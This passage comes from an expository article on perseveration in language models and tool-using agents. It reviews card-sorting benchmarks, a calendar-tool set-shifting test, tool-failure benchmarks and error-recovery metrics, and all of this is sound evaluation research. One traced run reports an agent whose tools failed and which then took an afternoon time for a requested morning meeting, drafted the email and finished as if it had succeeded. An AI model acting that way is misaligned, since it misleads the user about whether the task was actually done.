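Models may also misread cards shown as images. GPT-4o almost always counted six cards in a picture of five and sometimes miscounted the symbols, although it named every colour and shape correctly. A model that misreads a card can't learn the right thing from the feedback. For example, it may try to match by number, choose a card that matches on something else, and then drop the number rule even though it was correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described every card correctly, and with reasoning it did nearly as well on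 images as on text.

A model can also fall back on a rule from further in the past. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reflection-Bench*, gave 16 models a text version with 72 cards, in which the rule changed every 12 cards. The average accuracy, over all models and styles of prompt, was:

| Cards | Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Shape | 80% |
| 13–24 | Colour | 44% |
| 25–36 | Number | 26% |
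| 37–48 | Shape | 76% |
| 49–60 | Colour | 47% |
| 61–72 | Number | 45% |

Li and colleagues call this a "shape sink", because the models kept returning to shape after the rule had changed. The best two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 81% right overall, but their accuracy also dropped sharply in the third block. If no card fitted two rules, someone who never went back to a rejected rule would average about 88%, because they would still make an error or two finding each new rule.

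The models may have returned to shape because it was the first rule, or because it was the first feature in each card description, as in "triangle green 4". The rules always came in the same order. Starting some runs with the colour or number rule would have settled which explanation was right.

The scoring formula that Hao and colleagues use can miss perseveration when a model keeps returning to shape. In the third block the previous rule is colour, so the formula would count a return to shape as a non-perseverative error, even if the model had just been told several times that shape was wrong.

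### Two rates for two opposite errors

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, close this gap with a broader definition. A perseverative response, in their sense, is a return to any rule that feedback has ruled out since the last rule change. Let $E_t$ be the set of rules eliminated in this way by turn $t$, $r_t$ the rule that the model follows on that turn, and $L$ the number of turns. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The rate of perseverative responses is

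$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{E_t \neq \emptyset\}\;\mathbf{1}\{r_t \in E_t\}}{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{E_t \neq \emptyset\}}$$

The denominator includes only turns on which feedback has already eliminated at least one rule. This excludes the first card after a rule change, where human scoring counts the unavoidable error as perseverative. The woman in the earlier example, who kept sorting by colour after the rule changed to shape, would not be penalised for her first mistake. Two of her next five placements clearly followed colour, so her rate would be 40%, or 60% if the scorer also counted her ambiguous placement as sorting by colour.

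Failure to maintain set has a matching rate. A model has acquired a rule once it gives three correct answers in a row. If $T$ is the set of later turns under the same rule, and $y_t$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{FMS} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\{y_t = 0\}}{|T|}$$

A rule is complete after five correct answers in a row, so a model that makes no slips contributes only two turns per rule to $T$. A model that slips stays under the same rule, and all its further errors there also count, so the rate can rise very quickly. The rate also can't be compared with the standard human score, which is a count.

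The easy version of the test uses three rules, each twice, and ends after at most 64 cards. The hard version adds the background colour as a fourth feature and allows 96 cards. Haznitrama and colleagues vary how many of the hard cards are ambiguous: none, only the first after a rule change, or all except the first. On an ambiguous card, "correct" doesn't reveal which feature was responsible, so the model has to combine feedback from several cards. Their results tables do not separate these variants.

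The overall score for each completed rule is five divided by the number of cards the model needed, and an unfinished rule scores zero. One error per rule gives 5/6, or 0.83, so anything around 0.8 is close to the practical maximum. Ten models from 2025 did three runs of each version, reasoning before every answer. These are the results for the hard version:

| Model | Text: score | Text: PR | Text: FMS | Image: score | Image: PR | Image: FMS |
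|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0% | 0% | 0.79 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 1% | 0% | 0.81 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0% | 0% | 0.78 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 1% | 0% | 0.71 | 7% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.83 | 1% | 0% | 0.08 | 42% | 38% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.75 | 1% | 0% | 0.21 | 31% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0% | 0% | 0.28 | 35% | 44% |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.10 | 21% | 43% | 0.06 | 42% | 17% |
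| GLM 4.5V | 0.31 | 68% | 0% | 0.08 | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 51% | 48% | 0.07 | 79% | 50% |

Eleven young adults scored 0.79 on the hard text version and 0.74 on the hard image version. Seven of the ten models matched or came close to the human score on text, with almost no errors of either kind. These seven have essentially solved the text version of the card test, and the low scores from 2025 apply to earlier or smaller models.

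On hard text cards, GLM 4.5V and GLM 4.6V each got about 18% of their answers right, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them, but the two error rates do. GLM 4.5V never lost a rule once it had acquired it, but it returned to eliminated rules 68% of the time. GLM 4.6V did that much less often and instead made mistakes on 43% of the turns after it had acquired a rule. GLM 4.5V had done well on the easy text version, with a score of 0.77 and a perseveration rate of 2%, so one extra feature was enough to make it perseverate.

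The same model's perseveration rate can also vary between versions of the test. o4-mini's rate rose from zero on hard text to 35% on hard images. Some of the responses counted as perseveration may come from misread cards, because a model that mistakes one feature for another can choose the wrong key card while trying to follow the right rule.

A model's release date does not reliably predict its result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, completed five categories in every run when it reasoned from text, while the newer and very large Qwen3-VL-235B did badly even on the easy text version.

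### Whether the models already know the test

The Wisconsin test is famous, so descriptions of it are surely in the models' training data. Hao and colleagues shuffled the cards and the rules for each run, so a model can't have memorized the answers in their study. But it might recognize the test and recall that the rule will change.

To check whether the models were relying on familiarity with the test, Hao and colleagues disguised it. In their "ALIEN" version, the model sorts the astronomical systems of an extraterrestrial civilization by type of orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The logic is unchanged, and the three models again did well when they reasoned first and struggled when they answered at once. The researchers conclude that the models have "genuine cognitive flexibility". The result does show that the models don't depend on the familiar words, but it doesn't rule out that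 they learned a general strategy for puzzles of this type, which would still work with a different vocabulary.

Li and colleagues also tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on data from people taking psychological tests. It did no better than the original Llama on their benchmark, which they take as evidence against leaked test material. This evidence is weaker than it seems because Centaur learned to imitate human participants, who make mistakes.

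Comparing prompts gives better evidence that familiarity with card sorting isn't enough to do well on the test. GPT-4o had the same training in both conditions, yet it completed 0.3 categories when it answered at once and 4.6 when it reasoned. Familiarity might still help a model that reasons.

How much the prompt reveals may matter more. Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would involve a single feature and never a combination. When they removed the sentence about combinations, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6, GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 5.0 to 4.7. The prompt in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reveals more by listing the features, warning that "incorrect" can mean a changed rule, and instructing the model to stick with a feature until it stops working. An examiner tells a patient much less, so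 even a perfect score on this version doesn't mean that a model would have changed its rule without the hint.

### An open-book version of the test

A patient sees one card at a time and has to remember what happened before, while a model can reread every earlier card, answer and piece of feedback. The model might therefore do well just because it has a better record.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested this on their human participants, who took the test both with and without a full history on the screen. The history raised their average score modestly, from 0.78 to 0.84. The gain was larger in a memory game from the same study, where a visible history raised scores from 0.90 to 0.98. In the card-sorting test, the history showed which answers were right and wrong but not the rule, so people still had to work it out. The participants were healthy young adults, and a patient with a damaged hippocampus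 might benefit much more, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's score is comparable with a patient's.

Models can also fail to use a record they have, just as Luria's patient in Moscow got little help from her written list of colours. The 2024 models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* couldn't sort the cards, even though they could repeat 50 digits almost without error (people usually manage about seven). The models' accuracy also fell as the conversation grew longer.

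A shorter record may be more useful than a complete one. In one experiment, Haznitrama and colleagues added automatic notes to each message, listing which features the model had matched on its last six turns and whether each match was correct. Scores on the hard image version tended to improve, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The researchers suggest the notes help by spelling out the model's current guess about the rule. The notes also put the picture into words, which could explain the gain just as well for models that have trouble reading images.

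The open-book version is more relevant to coding agents because they also work from a visible record. Sorting cards is still very different from programming, and *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) comes somewhat closer by replacing the cards with tools.

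## An agent test in which the working tool changes without warning

Ye Ziwei released *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* in July 2026. Like the card-sorting test, it has a hidden rule that changes, but the model works inside a harness and calls tools for a simulated user who wants to arrange meetings. Each of three groups of calendar tools can find a free time when it is working. Only one group works at any moment, and the agent is not told when that changes.

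### Three groups of tools for one job

A typical request is for a 75-minute meeting between two named people on a Tuesday morning. The agent should use supporting tools to look up their preferences, time zones and free rooms, then find a slot and draft an email without sending it. It has 15 tools for finding the slot, in groups A, B and C of five each. All 15 take the same inputs, and their names, such as `calendar_lookup` and `slot_window_lookup`, don't indicate which is better. Each group has an instruction file listing its tools.

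A call to the working group always succeeds, and a call to either of the others always fails. The failure message gives no reason, like the examiner's "incorrect". One call to each group is therefore enough to find the one that works, though the agent has to discover this for itself.

A person taking the card test places each card only once, but an agent can call several tools in one turn (everything it does for one request). It can start with a group that doesn't work, get a failure, and still find the slot with another group in the same turn.

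Ye ran the test in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness from Nous Research. The runs never got long enough for the harness to shorten the history, so every earlier failure stayed in the context.

### The 90-turn schedule

Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye saves the session and resumes it in three branches: one where A works again, one where C works for the first time, and one where B still works. The branches can be compared directly because they share the same history up to that point. The two branches where the working group changed split again in the same way after turn 65 and end at turn 90.

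A string of letters describes each path. In ABC, for example, the working group changes from A to B and then to C. There are nine endpoints, three at turn 65 and six at turn 90. The branches without a change are controls that measure how often an agent leaves a group that still works.

Each of four models went through this tree 16 times. *BiasBusters* (2025) examines how models may favour one of several equivalent tools before anything has failed. Ye varied the order of the tools to keep such preferences from deciding the result. In a smaller check with GPT-5.5, Ye also swapped the roles of the three groups, and the group that had never worked before still got the fewest calls.

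### Target share and set-shifting accuracy

The main measure is the target share, $s_k$. It is the fraction of slot-finding calls that go to the working group in the stretch of turns after the $k$-th change point. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies these shares over all $K$ change points on a path:

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Suppose an agent makes half its calls to B in turns 16–40. Group A then starts working again, and the agent makes 80% of its calls to A in turns 41–65. Its accuracy is

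$$\Phi = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

A third stretch with a share of 0.5 would lower Φ to 0.2. Longer paths tend to have lower values for this reason alone, so Φ is comparable only between runs with the same number of change points.

A perfect score of 1 is almost impossible after a change, because the agent learns of the change only when a call fails. For example, an agent that tries both wrong groups on the first turn, then finds the working group and calls nothing else, would make 27 calls in 25 turns. Of those calls, 25 would go to the working group, a share of 0.93.

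Interpreting Φ requires two other measures. The off-target rate is the proportion of turns in which the agent never calls the working group. Task completion is the proportion in which it calls the working group at least once, uses the necessary supporting tools, and does nothing forbidden, such as sending the email. Extra calls to dead groups lower Φ but not task completion. An agent that calls one dead group and the working group once each on every turn would complete every task, but its Φ would be 0.25 after two change points and 0.125 after three.

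### Four models, two kinds of low score

These are the averages for the three branches after turn 40. The last three columns cover turns 41–65 only.

| Working group from turn 41 | Model | Φ | Target share | Off-target turns | Completed turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (return) | GPT-5.5 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0% | 100% |
| A (return) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.41 | 0.53 | 25% | 75% |
| A (return) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.45 | 0.74 | 17% | 74% |
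| A (return) | MiMo-V2.5 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0% | 99% |
| B (no change) | GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 2% | 98% |
| B (no change) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.86 | 6% | 94% |
| B (no change) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.70 | 19% | 80% |
| B (no change) | MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0% | 100% |
| C (new) | GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 13% | 87% |
| C (new) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.40 | 34% | 66% |
| C (new) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.15 | 0.23 | 57% | 39% |
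| C (new) | MiMo-V2.5 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 39% | 60% |

GPT-5.5 has one of the lowest accuracies but the best completion rate on the new group, because it usually reached the working group but kept calling others as well. Its Φ of 0.27 in the first branch and 0.28 in the second is close to the 0.25 of a hypothetical agent that always calls one extra dead group. The set of groups it called also varied from turn to turn, staying the same throughout a stretch only 9% of the time, compared with 50–66% for the other models.

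DeepSeek-V4-Pro more often committed to a single group. Its average target shares are misleading because few runs were near them. In most runs, the share was close to 0 or 1, depending on whether the agent had settled on the right group.

In one DeepSeek run that Ye traces, the agent settled on A at the start and was still calling it after C had replaced B. On the first turn after that change, it called two tools from A, one after the other, and both failed. Its reasoning was "All failed. Afternoon: 1:30 PM with Room 2A. Draft." The user had asked for a morning meeting, but the agent took the afternoon time from the time-zone tool, wrote the email and finished. It did much the same for the next 24 requests, which had different names and dates.

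Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 did well when A came back and badly when C took over. In one run it had been using both A and B. When both failed, it wrote that it would "try other tools" and made eight calls instead of three, all to tools from A and B. It was trying different tool names backed by the same group of services, much as the agent in the earlier pip example tried new commands that all compiled the same package.

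The path to the latest change made little difference. For every model, the final target shares on the paths ABAB and ABCB differed by at most 0.06. It mattered more whether the group had just changed and whether the new group had worked before.

The results do not seem to be specific to Hermes. Ye repeated a shorter version of the test, with four runs per model, in pi, an open-source coding agent with a different harness. DeepSeek's off-target rate there was 72% after the change to B and 75% after the change to C, and its target share recovered to 0.89 when A returned. These figures are roughly what would result if three of the four runs had stayed with A throughout. GPT-5.5 again kept reaching the working group. In six further runs in Hermes, Claude Opus 4.8 also called several groups when C was new, but it called A almost exclusively when A returned.

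### Changing the tool descriptions and the instructions

How many groups an agent calls depends partly on how the tools are described. To test this, Ye built two more domains, fault diagnosis in computer services, with four groups of tools, and cloud storage, with five. One version of the descriptions presents the groups as complementary sources that each cover a different part of the service, and the other presents them as rival providers that can all do the same job. Agents called fewer groups per turn with the rival descriptions in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. GPT-5.5 called all five storage groups on every turn with the complementary descriptions but averaged 1.15 with the rival ones, and its Φ rose from 0.00 to 0.28.

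With complementary tools, an agent can score near zero by following its instructions, so the low score is not a sign of rigidity. The agent is told that it needs all the groups to see the whole picture. If it calls all five, its target share is 0.2, which gives a Φ of 0.008 after three change points. Calling fewer groups does not guarantee that the agent calls the right one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite narrowed its storage calls from 3.47 groups to 1.23, but it mostly chose a group that did not work, and its Φ reached only 0.04.

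In the scheduling task, Ye also tried giving the agents a standing instruction before the run instead of a reminder after a failure. Ye told them to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups within a turn.

| Model | Φ without instruction | Φ with instruction | Off-target when the group is new, without | Off-target when the group is new, with |
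|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The two large gains probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 had rarely missed the working group, so most of its improvement must come from dropping the extra calls, which the instruction explicitly forbids. DeepSeek had missed the working group on about a third of the turns after it changed to a new one. With the instruction it stopped doing so, so it could evidently change groups but often didn't without being told to. In one run with the instruction, the agent tried B, A and C in turn on the first request after the change, found that C worked, and then called only C.

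Ye suggests that the other two models may need stronger prompts, outside control or different training. MiMo and Gemini score lowest of the four on a general index of model ability. Ye sees a link between models' ability and their response to the instruction, but four models are too few to establish one.

The instruction also reveals that a working tool may fail and describes the ideal response, so the agent no longer has to work out a policy from its own failures. It suits this test unusually well because failures here are never temporary, whereas those caused by a slow server or a flaky test might be.

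A more informative error message helped less. Ye reran one path five times with GPT-5.5 and four times with DeepSeek, using a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 called all three groups less often, but Φ hardly changed for either model (0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5, 0.34 to 0.36 for DeepSeek). Ye concludes that sparse feedback alone does not explain the rigidity. The wording weakens that conclusion, because "temporarily" gives the model a reason to try the same tool again later. A message that the tool had been shut down would have been a better test.

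### How much of this is perseveration

Ye counts a return to the previous group as perseveration only if the agent had first settled on that group, since otherwise it could not be stuck on it. An agent counts as settled if at least 80% of its calls in turns 36–40, just before the second change, went to B.

DeepSeek met this criterion in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When C then replaced B, DeepSeek missed the working group on 36% of turns in those runs, always by going back to B. Gemini missed it on 71% of turns, and 93% of its misses went back to B. Going back to B is close to the perseverative error of the card test. Since DeepSeek tended to miss on either nearly all turns of a run or almost none, probably about four of its twelve runs stayed with B to the end.

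The other models' low scores mostly have another explanation. GPT-5.5 and MiMo each settled on B in only two runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in none of six. MiMo usually had no single habit to give up, and Ye attributes its failures to difficulty forming one.

The criterion seems too narrow in excluding the DeepSeek run that stayed with A throughout. That run doesn't count because the agent never settled on B. But A had worked for 15 turns and then failed for dozens, while an alternative was available the whole time. By the working definition used here, this run is the clearest perseveration in the study. In the card test, too, a person can perseverate on a rule other than the last correct one.

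GPT-5.5's extra calls are harder to classify. Ye interprets them as hedging by an agent unsure which group will work, but the measures record only which groups an agent called in a turn, not the order. GPT-5.5 may have begun each request with a group that had failed twenty times and then moved on, which would be repeating a failed action, although it recovered within the turn. Or it may have called the other groups after the working one had succeeded, which would be checking for no obvious reason. Both patterns would produce the same target share and the same extra calls for the user.

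The task also partly excuses retrying, because each turn is a new request and a service that was down for the last meeting may be back for the next one. That justifies one retry, but not retrying for 25 requests in a row. Coding agents, by contrast, often repeat themselves within a single request. The time-zone tool also offered possible times, so an agent could write a plausible email without finding a working calendar tool, which made a failed lookup seem less serious than it was.

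All the tools are simulated, and the main results come from scheduling tasks. Programming errors usually contain more information than the bare failures in this test, and a programmer has to think of an alternative instead of choosing one from a list of tools. The test therefore isolates one part of the problem, whether an agent stops using a tool that no longer works when equivalent tools are listed.

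### Replanning when tools fail

Other tests of failing tools mostly measure whether the agent recovers, which is related to perseveration but much broader. In *CostBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked agents to find the cheapest of many possible tool sequences for travel-planning tasks, and sometimes banned a tool or changed the prices during the task. Banning tools lowered the rate at which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the exact cheapest sequence by about 5 to 10 percentage points. Price changes lowered it by around 20 points for GPT-5 and almost 40 for Gemini.

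The agents were told when a tool was banned but not when a price changed, so noticing a price change may have been harder than responding to it. The score does not measure repetition. An agent that immediately dropped a banned tool but then chose the second-cheapest sequence would fail, as would one that kept trying the banned tool.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, distinguished temporary faults, where an agent should retry, from permanent ones, where it should switch tools or, if there is no alternative, stop and report the problem. The prompt warned the agents that tools might fail. When the fault came with an error message, nine models recovered from an average of 81% of temporary faults but only 38% of permanent ones. This looks like a strong tendency to retry when switching is necessary, but the 38% also includes tasks with no alternative tool.

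When the prompt gave no warning and the task had a direct substitute for the failed tool, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from 68% of permanent faults and GPT-5.5 from 65%. When the substitute was a chain of several tools, the figures fell to 38% and 11%. Finding and carrying out the alternative is evidently a large part of the difficulty. Zhu and colleagues describe failed runs in which the agent keeps using the broken tool, and others in which it skips the step or gives up.

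An agent may also keep using an outdated method because it never learns that the method failed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed details of calendar, task-list and mail tools between two similar tasks. For example, they renamed the field for a meeting's participants from `attendees` to `guests`. If an agent used the old name, the service accepted the request but saved the meeting without participants.

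With complete documentation available, agents that had not done the earlier task succeeded 88–100% of the time, while those with outdated experience succeeded 26–49% of the time. In a version where the second task depended on the first, success fell with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten, similar to the effect of practice on the water-jar problems.

This is not perseveration under the working definition, because the agents got no negative feedback. Of the 97 agents that checked the saved result, 94 corrected their mistake. In another condition, the service returned the saved object after every change without being asked. Success rose from 45% to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures the agent received an object that showed the error and did nothing about it.

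*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) simulates a computer terminal and is the closest of these tests to a coding agent's work. It replaced the names of 28 commands with meaningless codes such as `fn_fc40`, so agents had to find out what each one did. Between tasks, it reassigned the codes of seven commands. Toh and colleagues counted "stale" calls, in which an agent used a code that no longer did what it had done before.

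A task needs four commands, and on average one of them has moved, so roughly one stale call per task is unavoidable. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.93 stale calls per task, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.33, and Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 3.67. In one Qwen run, the agent was using `fn_fc40` to search for files. After that code moved to another command, calls to it returned empty results, but the agent kept trying new search patterns, for instance guessing that the file name might end in a number. An empty result is weaker evidence than an error, since the pattern could have been wrong, but after several attempts the agent should have begun to doubt the command.

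Toh and colleagues also tested the opposite error in a separate condition, where commands timed out at random 15% of the time and the right response was to try again. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the command immediately after 72% of the timeouts, while GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, never did. When random timeouts were combined with reassigned codes and strict time limits, Claude's immediate retries rose to 84% and its stale calls to 5.32 per task. It did not complete all five tasks in any of these 20 runs, although it had done so in every run with only the timeouts or only the reassigned codes.

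## Scoring a change of strategy after an error message

A simple way to look for perseveration in a long run is to compare each failed action with the next one. *SciAgentGym*, released in February 2026, does this for agents that solve problems in physics, chemistry, materials science and biology with a library of 1,780 tools, all Python functions. A failed call returns an error message with some detail about the fault, so the feedback is closer to what a programmer gets than the bare failures of the calendar test. An agent gets at most 50 rounds of tool calls per attempt.

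### Four rates

Let $a_t$ be the action at step $t$, meaning a tool together with its inputs. Let $u_t$ be the tool alone and $y_t$ the result, either success or failure. Adaptation is the share of failures after which the agent does anything different:

$$\text{Adaptation} = P(a_{t+1} \neq a_t \mid y_t = \text{fail})$$

Tuning is the success rate when the agent keeps the tool and changes the inputs:

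$$\text{Tuning} = P(y_{t+1} = \text{success} \mid y_t = \text{fail},\ a_{t+1} \neq a_t,\ u_{t+1} = u_t)$$

Switching is the success rate when it changes the tool:

$$\text{Switching} = P(y_{t+1} = \text{success} \mid y_t = \text{fail},\ u_{t+1} \neq u_t)$$

Loop escape is the share of failures that do not lead to an identical action and another failure:

$$\text{Loop escape} = P(a_{t+1} \neq a_t \ \text{or}\ y_{t+1} = \text{success} \mid y_t = \text{fail})$$

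Take an invented run with three tools, A, B and C, and inputs x, y and z:

| Step | Action | Result | Change from the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A(x) | Fails | |
| 2 | A(x) | Fails | None |
| 3 | A(y) | Fails | Inputs |
| 4 | A(z) | Fails | Inputs |
| 5 | B(x) | Fails | Tool |
| 6 | C(x) | Succeeds | Tool |

The agent failed five times and did something different after four of those failures, so adaptation is 4/5. It changed only the inputs twice, without success, so tuning is 0/2. It changed the tool twice and succeeded once, so switching is 1/2. After one failure, it repeated the same action and failed again, so loop escape is 4/5.

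Despite its name, the switching rate doesn't measure how often an agent switches. An agent that changed tools after only one of a hundred failures would score 100% if that change happened to succeed. The frequency of switching in this run is 2 out of 5, which none of the four rates measures.

Adaptation and loop escape also have nearly the same value. They differ only when an identical repeat succeeds, which is rare unless the fault was temporary. Both compare an action only with the one just before it, so an agent that alternated between A(x) and A(y) for 50 rounds, failing every time, would get a perfect score on both.

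### What the rates show

Over 6,617 errors, the median model scored 32.9% on adaptation, 6.6% on tuning, 15.3% on switching and 35.7% on loop escape. Roughly two errors in three therefore led to exactly the same call again. The low scores on adaptation and loop escape are one finding, although the researchers describe a chain of four failures.

They take the low tuning rate as a sign that models cannot diagnose faulty inputs, but some errors have another cause. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find which colours of light a thin film reflects most strongly. Its first call contained ordinary numbers and failed with the message "Object of type function is not JSON serializable", which looks like a bug in the tool. Claude switched to another tool and got the answer. It later tried to compute a whole spectrum, giving the wavelengths first as `"380"` and `"750"` and then as `"380nm"` and `"750nm"`.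 Both calls failed, but Claude already had the correct answer and submitted it. The run scores 1/1 on switching and 0/1 on tuning.

The stronger models made fewer tool calls. GPT-5 solved 41.3% of the tasks with an average of 3.41 calls, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 23.4% with an average of 16.55. But across all models, the correlation between calls and success was only −0.18, so the number of calls alone is a weak predictor of success.

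The researchers also measured how often a correct action immediately followed a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 40% at steps 2–3, 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low. They conclude that strong models can recover from a difficult stretch where weak ones stay stuck. The contrast is plausible, but Claude's dip and rebound may be partly noise, because the later figures include only runs that were still unfinished.

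Some of the worst loops contain no errors. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B had to calculate the maximum torque that a steel rod inside an aluminium tube could bear. From round 7 to round 50 it alternated between the same two stress calculations, one for the steel and one for the aluminium, and never changed the load. Every call returned a valid number, so none of the four rates would detect the loop. In another task, GLM-4.6V extracted the same peaks from a spectrum from round 3 to round 33, with identical results, before it began sending empty inputs and getting errors. The error-free rounds count as perseveration if an unchanged result is negative feedback, and a competent programmer would probably consider it so after thirty repetitions.

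### Who decides what counts as one strategy

In the invented run, the agent changed its action after four of the five failures. If every use of A counts as one strategy, it changed its strategy after only two. If B is another way of starting the same program as A, as with the manual build of psycopg2, it changed only once. The rate of change for the same log can therefore be 80%, 40% or 20%, depending on what counts as a change.

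Exact matching takes little compute and gives everyone the same result. Some training studies count the distinct answers in a run, which depends on the same kind of comparison. Exact matching misses repeats that aren't identical, as in the install run, so it usually gives only a lower limit on repetition.

Comparing commands by similarity is meant to catch those, but a threshold on text similarity would misjudge both commands in the install run. It would count the command that would have worked as a repeat, because it differs from the first failed one by only seven characters. It would count the manual build as a change of strategy because the text looks nothing like the first command, even though it fails for the same reason.

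Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, tested agents that operate a simulated iPhone. They flagged a run as stuck if it contained three or more nearly identical actions in a row. For the strongest models, the rule also caught harmless behaviour, such as scrolling down a long list or tapping twice in almost the same place, so they stopped using it for those models. It worked for Qwen3.5, whose loops were unmistakable. When asked to set an alarm for 6:45, that model made the same swipe on the time picker 38 times in a row. The rule flagged 60 of Qwen3.5's 119 failed runs in the setting where models also received a text description of the screen.

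A second tap near the first is often a correction. When agents had only screenshots, 10% of Claude Opus 4.6's taps and 12% of GPT-5.4's were followed by another tap nearby on the next step, which Jang and colleagues interpret as retries after missing a button. These retries almost disappeared when agents could select a button by name. A scoring rule based on similarity between actions would count many of these corrections as repeats.

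A language model could read the whole log and judge which actions belong together. Jang and colleagues used a model to judge a different question, whether the agent had completed its task, and its verdicts matched human labels on 89% of 128 runs. On individual requirements, the judge made no mistakes about whether the agent had tapped something, but it disagreed with the humans on about 15% of those that depended on meaning, such as whether a summary was correct. Deciding whether two attempts share a strategy also depends on meaning. A bigger judge, the full GPT-5.4, did not help and wrongly rejected 27 successful runs.

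Human labels are the usual standard for checking such a judge, but people also disagree. Jang and colleagues divided the 128 runs among four people without overlap, so they couldn't measure how often two people would give the same verdict. For judging changes of strategy, it would make sense to have at least two programmers label the same runs before trusting their labels or the model's.

The calendar test in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* avoids the problem by assigning every tool to a group before the run starts. That is the most reliable solution, but it works only when the experimenter can list the strategies in advance.

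### Weak learning and a habit of repeating

An agent may repeat a failed strategy because the failure hardly changed its estimate of how well the strategy works, or because it tends to do whatever it did last. Even a perfect count of repeated strategies can't distinguish these causes. Psychologists separate them with a mathematical model from research on reversal learning. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two pictures, one of which usually earns a reward, and the experimenter switches which picture that is without warning.

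The model gives each option a value $Q$, which is roughly its expected chance of success. When the chosen option fails, its value falls by a fixed proportion:

$$Q \leftarrow Q - \alpha^{-} Q$$

The learning rate for failures, $\alpha^{-}$, is 0 for someone who ignores them and 1 for someone who writes off an option at once. (Successes raise $Q$ at a rate of their own.) The probability of repeating the old option instead of taking the alternative is then

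$$P(\text{repeat}) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_{\text{old}} + \kappa}}{e^{\beta Q_{\text{old}} + \kappa} + e^{\beta Q_{\text{alt}}}}$$

$\beta$ sets how closely choices follow the values. The last term, $\kappa$, is "stickiness", a bonus for the most recent choice whether or not it worked.

Suppose the old strategy has a value of 0.8, the alternative has 0.5, and $\beta$ is 5. A weak learner with $\alpha^{-} = 0.1$ and no stickiness lowers the old value to 0.72 after one failure. A habitual repeater with $\alpha^{-} = 0.6$ and $\kappa = 2$ lowers it to 0.32. What matters for the choice is the difference in value times $\beta$, plus any stickiness:

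$$5 \times (0.72 - 0.5) + 0 = 1.1 \qquad\qquad 5 \times (0.32 - 0.5) + 2 = 1.1$$

Both therefore repeat with the same probability, $1/(1 + e^{-1.1}) = 0.75$. The habitual repeater does so even though it already rates the alternative higher, a little like Luria's patient, who could state the rule and still not follow it. Further failures in a row separate them:

| Failures in a row | Weak learner repeats | Habitual repeater repeats |
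|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Very many | 0.08 | 0.38 |

At first the habitual repeater looks more flexible than the weak learner. From the seventh failure on, it is more likely to repeat the failed strategy, because its habit never fades, while the weak learner eventually learns from the failures.

The weak learner and the habitual repeater also behave differently after a switch. If both change to the alternative after two failures and it fails too, the weak learner returns to the old strategy with probability 0.73, while the habitual repeater tries the new one again with probability 0.91. A single error and the next command are not enough to distinguish them.

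### Fitting the model to people

Researchers fit the model to real behaviour by finding the values of $\alpha^{-}$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ that best predict each person's choices. Kanen, Ersche and colleagues (2019), in *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility*, did this for 18 people dependent on cocaine or amphetamines, 19 with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 19 healthy volunteers. Participants chose between two pictures and saw a smiling or frowning face as feedback. The correct picture switched after 10 to 15 correct choices. On about 15% of trials, a correct choice got a frown, and participants knew this would sometimes happen.

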